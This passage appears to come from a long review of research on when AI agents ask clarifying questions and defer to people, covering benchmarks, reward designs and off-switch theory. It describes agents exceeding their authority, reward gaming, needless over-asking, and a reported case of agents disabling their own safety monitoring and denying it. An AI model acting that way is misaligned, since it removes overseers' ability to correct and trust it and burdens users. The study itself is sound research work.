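With four blockers, the threshold is 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. It stays the same no matter how many questions the agent has already asked, whereas Ask-F1's threshold is half the current score, so it changes as the score does. Under the cost rule from the first section, a 15% threshold would suit a job where a question takes 5 minutes and a missed blocker causes about half an hour of rework.

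The reward still allows some indiscriminate asking. An agent with 20 doubts about a task, four of them real, earns 2.2 − 1.6 = 0.6 by asking about them all. With 30 doubts, four of them still real, it would earn 2.2 − 2.6 = −0.4, so it would do better to ask nothing.

The paper also describes a "gate" that sets the final term to zero unless the agent has found at least one blocker. The gate has no effect, because an agent that finds no blockers has found 0/*k* of them, which already makes the term zero. Elfeki and colleagues say the gate prevents the model from learning to avoid questions, but only the reward for hits discourages silence. A model whose questions hit less than about 15% of the time would still earn more by asking nothing.

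The stated reward has no term for solving the task. Like Ask-F1, it also doesn't measure whether the agent asks in time or uses the answers.

### Did the model learn a general skill?

Scale AI reports that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on SQL and 17 on software. Pass rates also rose, even though the reward didn't depend on them, which suggests that the model used at least some of the answers. Each domain had only 30 test tasks, so one task changes the pass rate by 3.3 points. The Ask-F1 gains are more reliable because they are based on roughly 120 SQL blockers and 107 software blockers.

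The model trained only on SQL also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Elfeki and colleagues describe these transfer gains as smaller but consistent. They conclude that the model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it" rather than picking up tricks specific to one domain.

Transfer rules out some narrow explanations, since a model that had only learned to ask which database column to use would gain nothing on software. But the two domains have a lot in common besides uncertainty. Every task has three to five blockers, the answers are never in the files, and the same Llama model decides which questions to accept. A model could learn that ask_human() is worth using, that about four questions per task is right, and that a question has to name one specific detail. These habits would all carry over from SQL to software, and none requires the model to recognise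 when it can't work something out.

Precision rose along with recall, so the model didn't simply ask more questions. However, learning to phrase questions in a way that Llama accepts would also raise precision. Including clear tasks as controls would help separate these explanations, because a model that had learned to detect gaps would ask almost no questions on them, while one that had learned to ask four questions per task would still ask four. Another test could replace ask_human() with a simulated user that answers in its own words.

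It would also help to compare the trained model with an untrained one told to ask several specific questions. Instructions alone made Codex ask far more questions, so some of the improvement may not need training.

### Certainty-weighted rewards on When2Call

Suri and colleagues trained models on When2Call, a dataset of requests, each with a list of tools. The model takes one step for each request. It can call a tool, ask a question, decline or answer directly. The plain reward gives up to 1.5 points for the format of the response, 1 for the right tool call and 2 for the right kind of action.

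The certainty-weighted version multiplies the points for the kind of action by a weight based on certainty, which is calculated with the same formula as in SAGE-Agent. For a tool call, the weight is the certainty of the call. For a question, it is 1 minus the certainty of the call that the model would otherwise have made. If the model correctly asks about a yes-or-no argument, it earns 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1 point. If the missing argument could be anything, the model earns almost 2 points. The paper's appendix applies the weight only to the points for the kind of action, as described here, but its main text applies it to the whole reward.

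One weakness is that the model itself writes the unfinished call that determines this certainty. It could raise its reward from 1 point to 1.5 by marking a second yes-or-no argument as unknown, even if it knew the value. The reward therefore encourages the model to overuse the "unknown" mark, despite an instruction in the prompt not to.

Suri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them in three ways. The table gives accuracy.

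| Model and test | Untrained | Plain reward | Certainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, free response | 36.5% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| 3B, multiple choice | 39.5% | 40.0% | 44.7% |
| 3B, probability of each option | 34.5% | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| 7B, free response | 36.7% | 45.1% | 62.9% |
| 7B, multiple choice | 39.7% | 44.9% | 46.2% |
| 7B, probability of each option | 35.3% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

The 3B model's main reported improvement, from 36.5% to 65.2%, is for free responses. The plain reward produced nearly two thirds of the gain, and the weighting added the last 10 points. Suri and colleagues take the large free-response gains as a sign that the models developed robust internal representations of when clarification is needed. The third test, which checks which of several written options the model gives the highest probability, is evidence against this. On that test, the certainty-weighted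 models barely beat the untrained ones and did worse than those trained with the plain reward. Perhaps training mostly taught the models how to begin a response. The figures also come from the best of three training runs.

The labels are also rough, because Suri and colleagues sorted the training examples by keyword. They took a question mark to mean a request for information and "sorry" to mean a refusal, so a tool call that ended with "Anything else?" might be mislabelled.

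When2Call includes requests where the right action is to call a tool or decline, so a needless question lowers accuracy. But the results don't separate needless questions from other mistakes.

### AskBench and the cost of answering early

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduced AskBench, a set of 800 conversations based on exam-style questions in mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning. Half of them, called AskMind, leave out details. The other half, called AskOverconfidence, keep the details but add a false claim, for example that the diabetes drug metformin works mainly by stimulating insulin. Each conversation has a checklist of details to obtain or claims to correct. The tested model must give its answer by its third turn. A language model plays the user, ticks off the checklist and grades the answer.

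The training reward uses the same kind of checklist:

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Asks about every item | 1.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about some items | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of the items | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Gives an answer | −2.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Asks another question | −2.0 |

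Read literally, the formula penalises any answer before the last turn, even a correct one. Suppose a model gets every missing detail with its first question. If it answers correctly on its second turn, it earns 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. If it repeats the question and answers correctly on its third turn, it earns 3.0, because the formula doesn't exclude items the model has already asked about. The training code may handle this differently, but the formula as written rewards repeated questions, which people find irritating.

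Zhao and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on missing details and another on false claims.

| Test and model | Correct answers | Resolved the whole checklist | Kept asking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskMind: untrained | 33% | 21% | 0.3% |
| AskMind: trained on missing details | 62% | 68% | 3% |
| AskMind: trained on false claims | 62% | 81% | 14% |
| AskOverconfidence: untrained | 44% | 19% | 1% |
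| AskOverconfidence: trained on missing details | 63% | 64% | 21% |
| AskOverconfidence: trained on false claims | 55% | 89% | 46% |

Both models improved a lot on both tests, but they also asked more questions after they had everything they needed. The model trained on false claims did this in nearly half of the AskOverconfidence conversations, and it gave fewer correct answers there than the other trained model.

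Zhao and colleagues also tested directly for needless questions, using vague and clear instructions from an older benchmark called IN3. The untrained model asked questions on 65% of the vague instructions and none of the clear ones. The two trained models asked on 94% and 100% of the vague instructions, but also on 38% and 50% of the clear ones. All the published rates fit a sample of 17 vague and 8 clear instructions, so the trained models probably asked needlessly in three and four cases. That is too few for a reliable rate, but the reward would be expected to produce such an increase. Zhao and colleagues treat the needless asking as a cautious bias that developers can adjust.

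Some of the other scores are harder to believe. Training on false claims raised accuracy on ordinary, complete questions in the medical exam set MedQA from 65% to 99%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 31% to 78%. Learning to correct a user's mistakes shouldn't give a small model that much medical and scientific knowledge. The training questions may have overlapped with the test questions, or the model may have learned to write answers that the judge model accepts, since the same judge graded the tests and supplied the training rewards. An outside judge confirmed that the model trained on missing details beat the untrained one on AskMind, so the main result doesn't depend entirely on the original judge.

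### Rewarding information gained

A checklist requires someone, or some model, to list the missing details in advance. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, needed only a written statement of what the user really wants. Their reward measures how much a question and its answer raise the probability that the model assigns to that statement:

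reward = average log-probability of each token of the goal after the exchange − the same average before it.

If the exchange raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) from 50% to 58%, the reward is ln(0.58/0.50), or about 0.15. The model's average reward was roughly that after 200 training steps. Asking nothing earns zero, and a distracting question can earn a negative reward. During training, the simulated user revealed facts only in reply to specific questions, so that the model couldn't earn the reward by asking vague ones.

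Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B to decide, after each of another agent's tool calls, whether to ask the user a question. They trained it on retail tasks from τ-bench and tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With Qwen3 8B as the agent, average success was 15.4% with no questions, 14.9% with the untrained 1.7B model asking and 17.8% with the trained one. Training reduced the number of questions per task from 4.2 to 1.3.

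There was little room for improvement, because the same agent succeeded only 18% of the time even when it received the complete request from the start. Most of its failures were therefore not caused by missing information.

Removing the "before" term should make no difference, provided that silence gets the corresponding score. The training algorithm samples several questions at the same point in a conversation and compares each reward with the group's average, so a term that is the same for every question cancels out. Yet when Deng and colleagues trained a version without the term, its success rate was only 12.8%, and they concluded that measuring the change in probability is essential. Either they scored silence differently in that version, or two equivalent training runs can differ by 5 points, in which case a gain of 2.4 points could easily be luck.

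Results with other agents are more reassuring, since the trained questioner improved the success rates of all five in both domains. The individual results give an average gain of 3.4 points, although the paper reports 3.7. The main results don't include a separate test on complete requests, so the only evidence that the model learned to avoid needless questions is that it asked fewer questions overall.

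### CLEAT compares asking with carrying on

A user's answer can give an agent new information without helping it do the task. If the agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline, learning which airline the user prefers doesn't help, but learning that the user must arrive by noon might settle the choice. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards the result of the task and measures how much a question changes it.

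At a given point in a conversation, their method runs the agent forward several times with the same hidden user goal. In some runs it first asks about a particular detail, and in others the agent carries on as it would have anyway, which may include asking questions of its own. The value of the question is

average score after asking − average score when carrying on.

If two runs that continue without asking score 0 and 1, and two that ask first both score 1, the question's value is the difference in average score, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The method usually makes five runs at each point: two that continue without asking, two with a question expected to be valuable, and one with a different question in case that expectation is wrong. The runs are used to train both the agent and a small controller that predicts a question's value. After training, the controller asks a question only if its predicted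 value is above zero.

Huang and colleagues compared this with other ways of training Qwen3 4B. The table shows four of their ten settings. The travel and airline columns cover tasks with a simulated customer, and the IN3 column shows the share of instructions on which the agent correctly chose whether to ask.

| Training | Travel | Airline | AskMind accuracy | IN3 choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 24% | 39% | 66% |
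| Reward for the task result only | 42% | 24% | 40% | 66% |
| Information-gain reward | 44% | 25% | 43% | 67% |
| CLEAT | 64% | 35% | 48% | 84% |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings, though some of the leads are small. On the airline tasks, a training-free method that asks when the user's intent seems uncertain reached 33%. An ordinary reward for the task result did little to improve when agents asked. Comparing asking with carrying on seems to help because, unlike that reward, it separates runs that succeeded because of a question from runs that would have succeeded anyway.

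The IN3 test includes complete instructions, but needless questions are counted only as part of the 84% overall accuracy. CLEAT asked a question on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Since the 84% is an average over vague and complete instructions, accuracy on the complete ones must be below 84%, so CLEAT asked needlessly on more than 16% of them. An agent that always asked would also score well if most of the instructions are vague. CLEAT may ask needlessly partly because it doesn't penalize a question unless the benchmark does. A useless question then has a value of zero, so the agent asks it if the controller overestimates that value even slightly.

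On AskMind, CLEAT resolved the whole checklist in 35% of conversations, compared with 68% for the model that Zhao and colleagues trained on missing details. The base models and training data differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. But a gap in that direction makes sense, because a reward based on results gives an agent no reason to ask about a detail it can guess, while a checklist reward encourages it to ask even when its guess would have been right.

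## What the scores show about deference to people

Deference means leaving a decision to a person with the relevant knowledge or authority. Clarification benchmarks measure only part of this. Suppose a manager asks an agent to clean up a customer database. If the agent asks how many months without a purchase make a customer inactive, it is asking for a fact. If it asks whether it may delete the 4,000 inactive accounts, it is asking for permission, and it may already know everything it needs to delete them. If the manager then writes "Stop, the lawyers need those records", the agent has to accept the correction, even if it was sure the deletion was fine.

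### Mostly questions of fact

HiL-Bench mainly tests whether agents ask for facts. In one blocker that Elfeki and colleagues list, a program must show a warning when someone uses an outdated interface, but the agent isn't given the wording or version number for the warning. An agent that asks gets the exact details from ask_human(), and nobody grants or refuses permission.

The contradictory blockers look more like decisions. One software task requires showing only the strongest confidence rating for each security vulnerability, but also requires keeping every rating. At a real company, someone with authority over the product would have to choose. In HiL-Bench, the choice is already in the registry, so the agent gets it the same way it gets any other fact.

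ClarifyBench is similar. An agent that asks where to put a signature learns the position and fills in the argument. The infeasible requests come closer to testing whether an agent will object, but an agent told to put 60 gallons into a 50-gallon tank still only needs a workable number. The follow-up requests only add work, so they don't test whether the agent would abandon a task it had already started.

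An agent could therefore score perfectly and still exceed its authority. On the question about quick pit stops, it might ask about every blocker, write the correct query and then delete an old table it considered useless. Its Ask-F1 would be 100%, and the query would pass unless the deletion changed the result. On a software task, it might switch off an audit log that none of the tests cover. An agent that would ignore an order to stop wouldn't lose points either, because ask_human() never returns one.

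Some benchmarks test other kinds of deference. In one part of *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a user asks a model to make an important life decision and says that they will act on the answer. The model should leave the decision to the user, regardless of how much information it has. Models did this so consistently in early trials that the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent yields control to an expert when it should, even though it never worked with one during training.

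### Sorting the failed runs

HiL-Bench's analysis of failed runs is more informative about deference than its scores. Elfeki and colleagues had a language model, Sonnet-4, classify more than 3,600 failures by the four models they tested in April. Sonnet-4 first labeled each failure as a problem of tool use, logic or alignment, where alignment means that the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. It then chose a more specific type, such as never making the essential tool call.

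When the judge repeated its classifications, the results matched almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.928, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they could still be wrong. Elfeki and colleagues read random samples and revised the instructions until they found no systematic disagreements, but they don't report how often people agreed with the judge.

The detailed SQL figures cover 1,147 classified failures in 24 groups, some as small as 13. The table converts the published percentages back into counts.

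| Type of failure on SQL tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief, out of logic failures, no ask_human() | 40 of 97 | 42 of 99 | 75 of 99 | 85 of 96 |
| The same, with ask_human() | 44 of 86 | 47 of 83 | 81 of 96 | 77 of 98 |
| Never made the key call, out of tool-use failures, no ask_human() | 33 of 40 | 28 of 50 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 19 |
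| The same, with ask_human() | 21 of 30 | 3 of 17 | 0 of 13 | 3 of 18 |
| Submitted despite evidence of error, out of alignment failures, no ask_human() | 9 of 20 | 4 of 22 | 3 of 15 | 5 of 25 |
| The same, with ask_human() | 8 of 20 | 11 of 35 | 6 of 21 | 12 of 34 |

The GPT models usually failed by reasoning from a wrong belief. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though, according to the business information, that column did not exist in the production database. In another, the request was for mentorship badges, but the model searched for badges of any kind. Giving the models ask_human() hardly changed this pattern, which makes sense because an agent that doesn't notice it has changed the goal has no reason to ask about it.

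Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, using two to five times as many tokens as the other models, but often never ran the query it needed. Elfeki and colleagues put most weight on the 45% of its alignment failures in which Claude recognised that it was stuck or that its answer was wrong, and submitted the answer anyway. They conclude that noticing uncertainty and resolving it are separate skills.

That may be true, but the 45% is weak evidence for it. It is nine failures out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 66%. It also comes from the runs without ask_human(), when Claude had nobody to ask. With the tool available, Claude did the same in eight of 20 alignment failures (40%), compared with 29 of 90 (32%) for the other three models together. That difference could easily be due to chance.

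Gemini changed the most when help was available. Tool-use failures in which it never made the key call fell from 28 to 3, and those in which it made a faulty call fell from 19 to 14. Because the first kind fell much further, faulty calls rose from 38% to 82% of its tool-use failures, while missing calls fell from 56% to 18%. Elfeki and colleagues interpret this shift as a change in how Gemini failed, with access to a person prompting it to take mostly incorrect actions, but the counts suggest a more favourable reading. However, Gemini's alignment failures increased from 22 to 35.

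### Habits or family traits?

Elfeki and colleagues describe these patterns as stable properties of the models across SQL and software tasks, but their software results only partly support this. They report that the models' failures on software tasks converged on the same few types. GPT-5.4 never made the key call in a larger share of its tool-use failures on software than on SQL, a difference of 33 points. Gemini left more software work unfinished with ask_human() than without it. Claude had sometimes stated that a SQL task was infeasible, but a manual check of the software runs found no model doing so.

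There is even less evidence for traits shared by whole model families, because the analysis included two GPT models but only one Claude and one Gemini. Trinh and colleagues later found some similarities within families in SWE-agent, where GPT models tended to ask early and Claude models explored more before asking. But GPT-5.5 did not show this tendency when run in Codex. Models in the same family can also score very differently, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 do on the leaderboard run by Elfeki and colleagues. The spring patterns are better understood as behaviors of particular models in one harness, and they may not apply to the models people use now.

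### Why an uncertain agent gains by consulting

Theorists have studied when an agent has a reason to defer at all. The usual starting point is Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, *U*, may be positive or negative. The robot wants what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or propose the action and let the person allow or block it. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's expected gain from consulting them is

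Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E is the expected value according to the robot's own beliefs. The gain is never negative, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same reasoning as in the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

In the database example, suppose deleting the accounts saves 10 hours of work if nobody needs them and adds 20 hours if somebody does. The table shows the agent's expected net savings if it acts alone, consults a manager who is always right, or consults one who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

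| Agent's confidence that deletion is fine | Acts alone | Consults a perfect manager | Consults a manager who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 hours | 7.0 hours | 6.35 hours |
| 95% | 8.5 hours | 9.5 hours | 8.98 hours |
| 99% | 9.7 hours | 9.9 hours | 9.40 hours |

Consulting the perfect manager gains six hours when the agent is 70% confident, but only 0.2 hours when it is 99% confident. With the fallible manager, acting alone has the better expected result once the agent's confidence exceeds about 97%.

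This holds even when the agent's confidence is unjustified. Suppose somebody needs such accounts 30% of the time, but the agent puts the chance at 1%. Consulting the perfect manager would save six hours on average, but the agent expects it to save only 0.2. If the interruption takes half an hour, the agent deletes the accounts without asking and loses an average of 5.5 hours compared with asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

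They also derive a formula for the case in which the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

Here *π*′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when the person has better judgement. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The paper's example of poor judgement is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not be able to switch it off.

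Later work reaches similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off. A robot that is too certain, and knows that the person is irrational, has less reason to defer, but one that is too uncertain consults the person so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty.

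HiL-Bench favours consulting a person because its simulated user is always right and is the only source of the answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other ways to learn might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. An agent that asks readily in HiL-Bench might therefore behave differently if it had another source of answers or a reason to doubt the person.

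The theory also only partly explains permission. In the model, a robot defers because it expects a better result, so a confident robot may rationally bypass a person it considers fallible. But an accountant needs the required signature on a payment no matter how sure they are that it is correct. To respect that kind of authority, an agent needs a rule that holds regardless of its confidence, and neither the value of information nor Ask-F1 provides one.

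### When a correction can replace a question

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this theory to language models. Their assistant, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates how the user would answer a question under each meaning and estimates how much that answer would improve its response. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering the question.

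In simulated cooking tasks where the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of those preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. The penalty per question was only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference earns 1, so REVOIR mostly stayed silent because it estimated that asking would help little, not because of the penalty.

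REVOIR also estimates the value of acting and letting the user correct the result. One test used ambiguous factual questions and a small Llama model. When REVOIR's first answer ended the conversation, it asked between 1.9 and 5.6 questions per conversation, depending on its word limits. When the user could correct that answer, it needed two to four questions and corrections combined, and its answers were about as good. For every other method, allowing corrections increased the combined number of questions and corrections.

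Accepting a correction can therefore be an efficient substitute for asking, at least when mistakes are easy to fix. In that test, the cost function depended only on message length. If the agent has already deleted the customer accounts, a correction such as "no, I meant the test accounts" may come too late. An agent should give more weight to asking when its action is hard to undo. REVOIR's general cost function allows for this, but the experiment didn't test it.

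Models without REVOIR's explicit calculation did not adapt in this way. With a standard prompt, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning efforts above the low setting, and its accuracy improved only slightly and inconsistently. More reasoning may have increased the model's confidence in one interpretation, though the study didn't measure this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

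According to *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), models sometimes ask for help even when it is certain to lower their score. In one task, the average score rose by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question when a separate rule chose between the model's answer and an expert model's answer based on expected score. How often an agent asks therefore doesn't show whether it has weighed the benefit of asking against the penalty, so a test needs to vary both.

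### What deployed agents stop for

The best public data on this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The table lists the most common reasons it stopped, from a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

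| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

HiL-Bench's questions are most like the 13% of stops. Together with the requests for diagnostic information, these questions of fact make up about a third of the stops. The other three reasons make up 58% and mostly concern what the person wants to do or what the agent may use. A choice between two reasonable designs often has no right answer until someone makes it, and HiL-Bench's objectivity criterion excludes such questions.

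These figures are limited because Claude itself classified the reasons and the data covers one company's product. Anthropic also acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The data can't show how often Claude should have asked but didn't. Some of those cases are probably among the interruptions, since people interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction 32% of the time.

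Whether an agent waits for permission also depends on its harness. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, whether or not the model would have asked. Experienced users turn this off more often, with full automatic approval rising from about 20% of sessions among newer users to more than 40% among people with 750 sessions. They also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. As people gain experience, they seem to rely less on approving actions and more on correcting the agent, so it matters more that the agent accepts corrections. The study doesn't report how well Claude did so.

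### Instructions as evidence

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent should treat an instruction as a clue to the result the person needs. In its main example, a checkout page keeps timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries each payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly will charge customers twice. Asking the owner wouldn't necessarily help, because the owner doesn't know that the payments went through.

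The TiGanEval benchmark has 64 tasks with five requirements each. The user doesn't know some of the requirements, but the agent can discover all of them from the project. This is the reverse of HiL-Bench. When eight leading models received the user's partial instruction instead of complete instructions, the rate at which they met every requirement on the first attempt fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, fell from 64% to 11%.

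After a failed attempt, the simulated user described one visible consequence, such as a customer who had paid twice. The models fixed 45% of the reported problems on their next attempt, 15% on the one after, and 40% on neither. In 84% of those unfixed cases, the same model met the requirement when the instructions stated it from the start. So the models could usually do the work, but they often repaired the symptom without finding the rule behind it. This test is harder than obeying a plain order to stop, so the failures don't show that agents resist correction, but an agent can accept a correction willingly and still fail to act on it properly.

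Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed runs, which show that an agent can fail by deferring too little or too much. In 25, the agent replaced a rule in the project's documents with one of its own and kept it through several attempts. In 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.

Users report both problems too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users described, and found that 3.6% involved unwarranted certainty and 1.4% involved agents deferring to a user's preferences despite opposing evidence. These are shares of reported problems, so they don't measure how often agents behave this way.

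An agent that reads beyond the literal instruction may do more than anyone authorised. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents using its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. An agent with perfect blocker recall could do the same, because it can know every detail of a task and still be wrong about what it is allowed to do.

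### The case against frequent asking

Asking more often isn't always more deferential, because each question gives the person work. Liu and colleagues studied 100 real sessions between programmers and agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something necessary. But 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have come from the project itself. If an agent had asked about all the useful requirements that were added later, about half of its questions would have given the user work that the agent could have done.

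Asking can also shift responsibility to the person who answers. Suppose the manager has approved 60 requests in a row and no longer reads them. In the off-switch model, a person who allows every action adds no information, so consulting them is worth no more than acting alone. In the database example, if the agent is 70% confident, the expected benefit is one hour whether or not it asks, compared with seven hours if it asks an attentive manager. But if it asks and the deletion turns out to be a mistake, the log will record the manager's approval.

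Anthropic similarly argues against requiring people to approve every action. It expects such rules to create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and thinks people should instead be able to monitor the agent and intervene. The company sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in fewer required approvals. Still, the off-switch model supports the basic point, because an approval is less useful when the person giving it pays less attention.

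The objection is strongest for facts the agent could look up and steps the person can easily reverse. It is much weaker for decisions that belong to the person, such as whether to destroy records, because the agent can't take over that responsibility by working harder. Such decisions may be rare enough to leave to people. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents using its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If that estimate is roughly right, asking for approval of only those actions would mean about one request per 125 tool calls, few enough that a manager might read each one.
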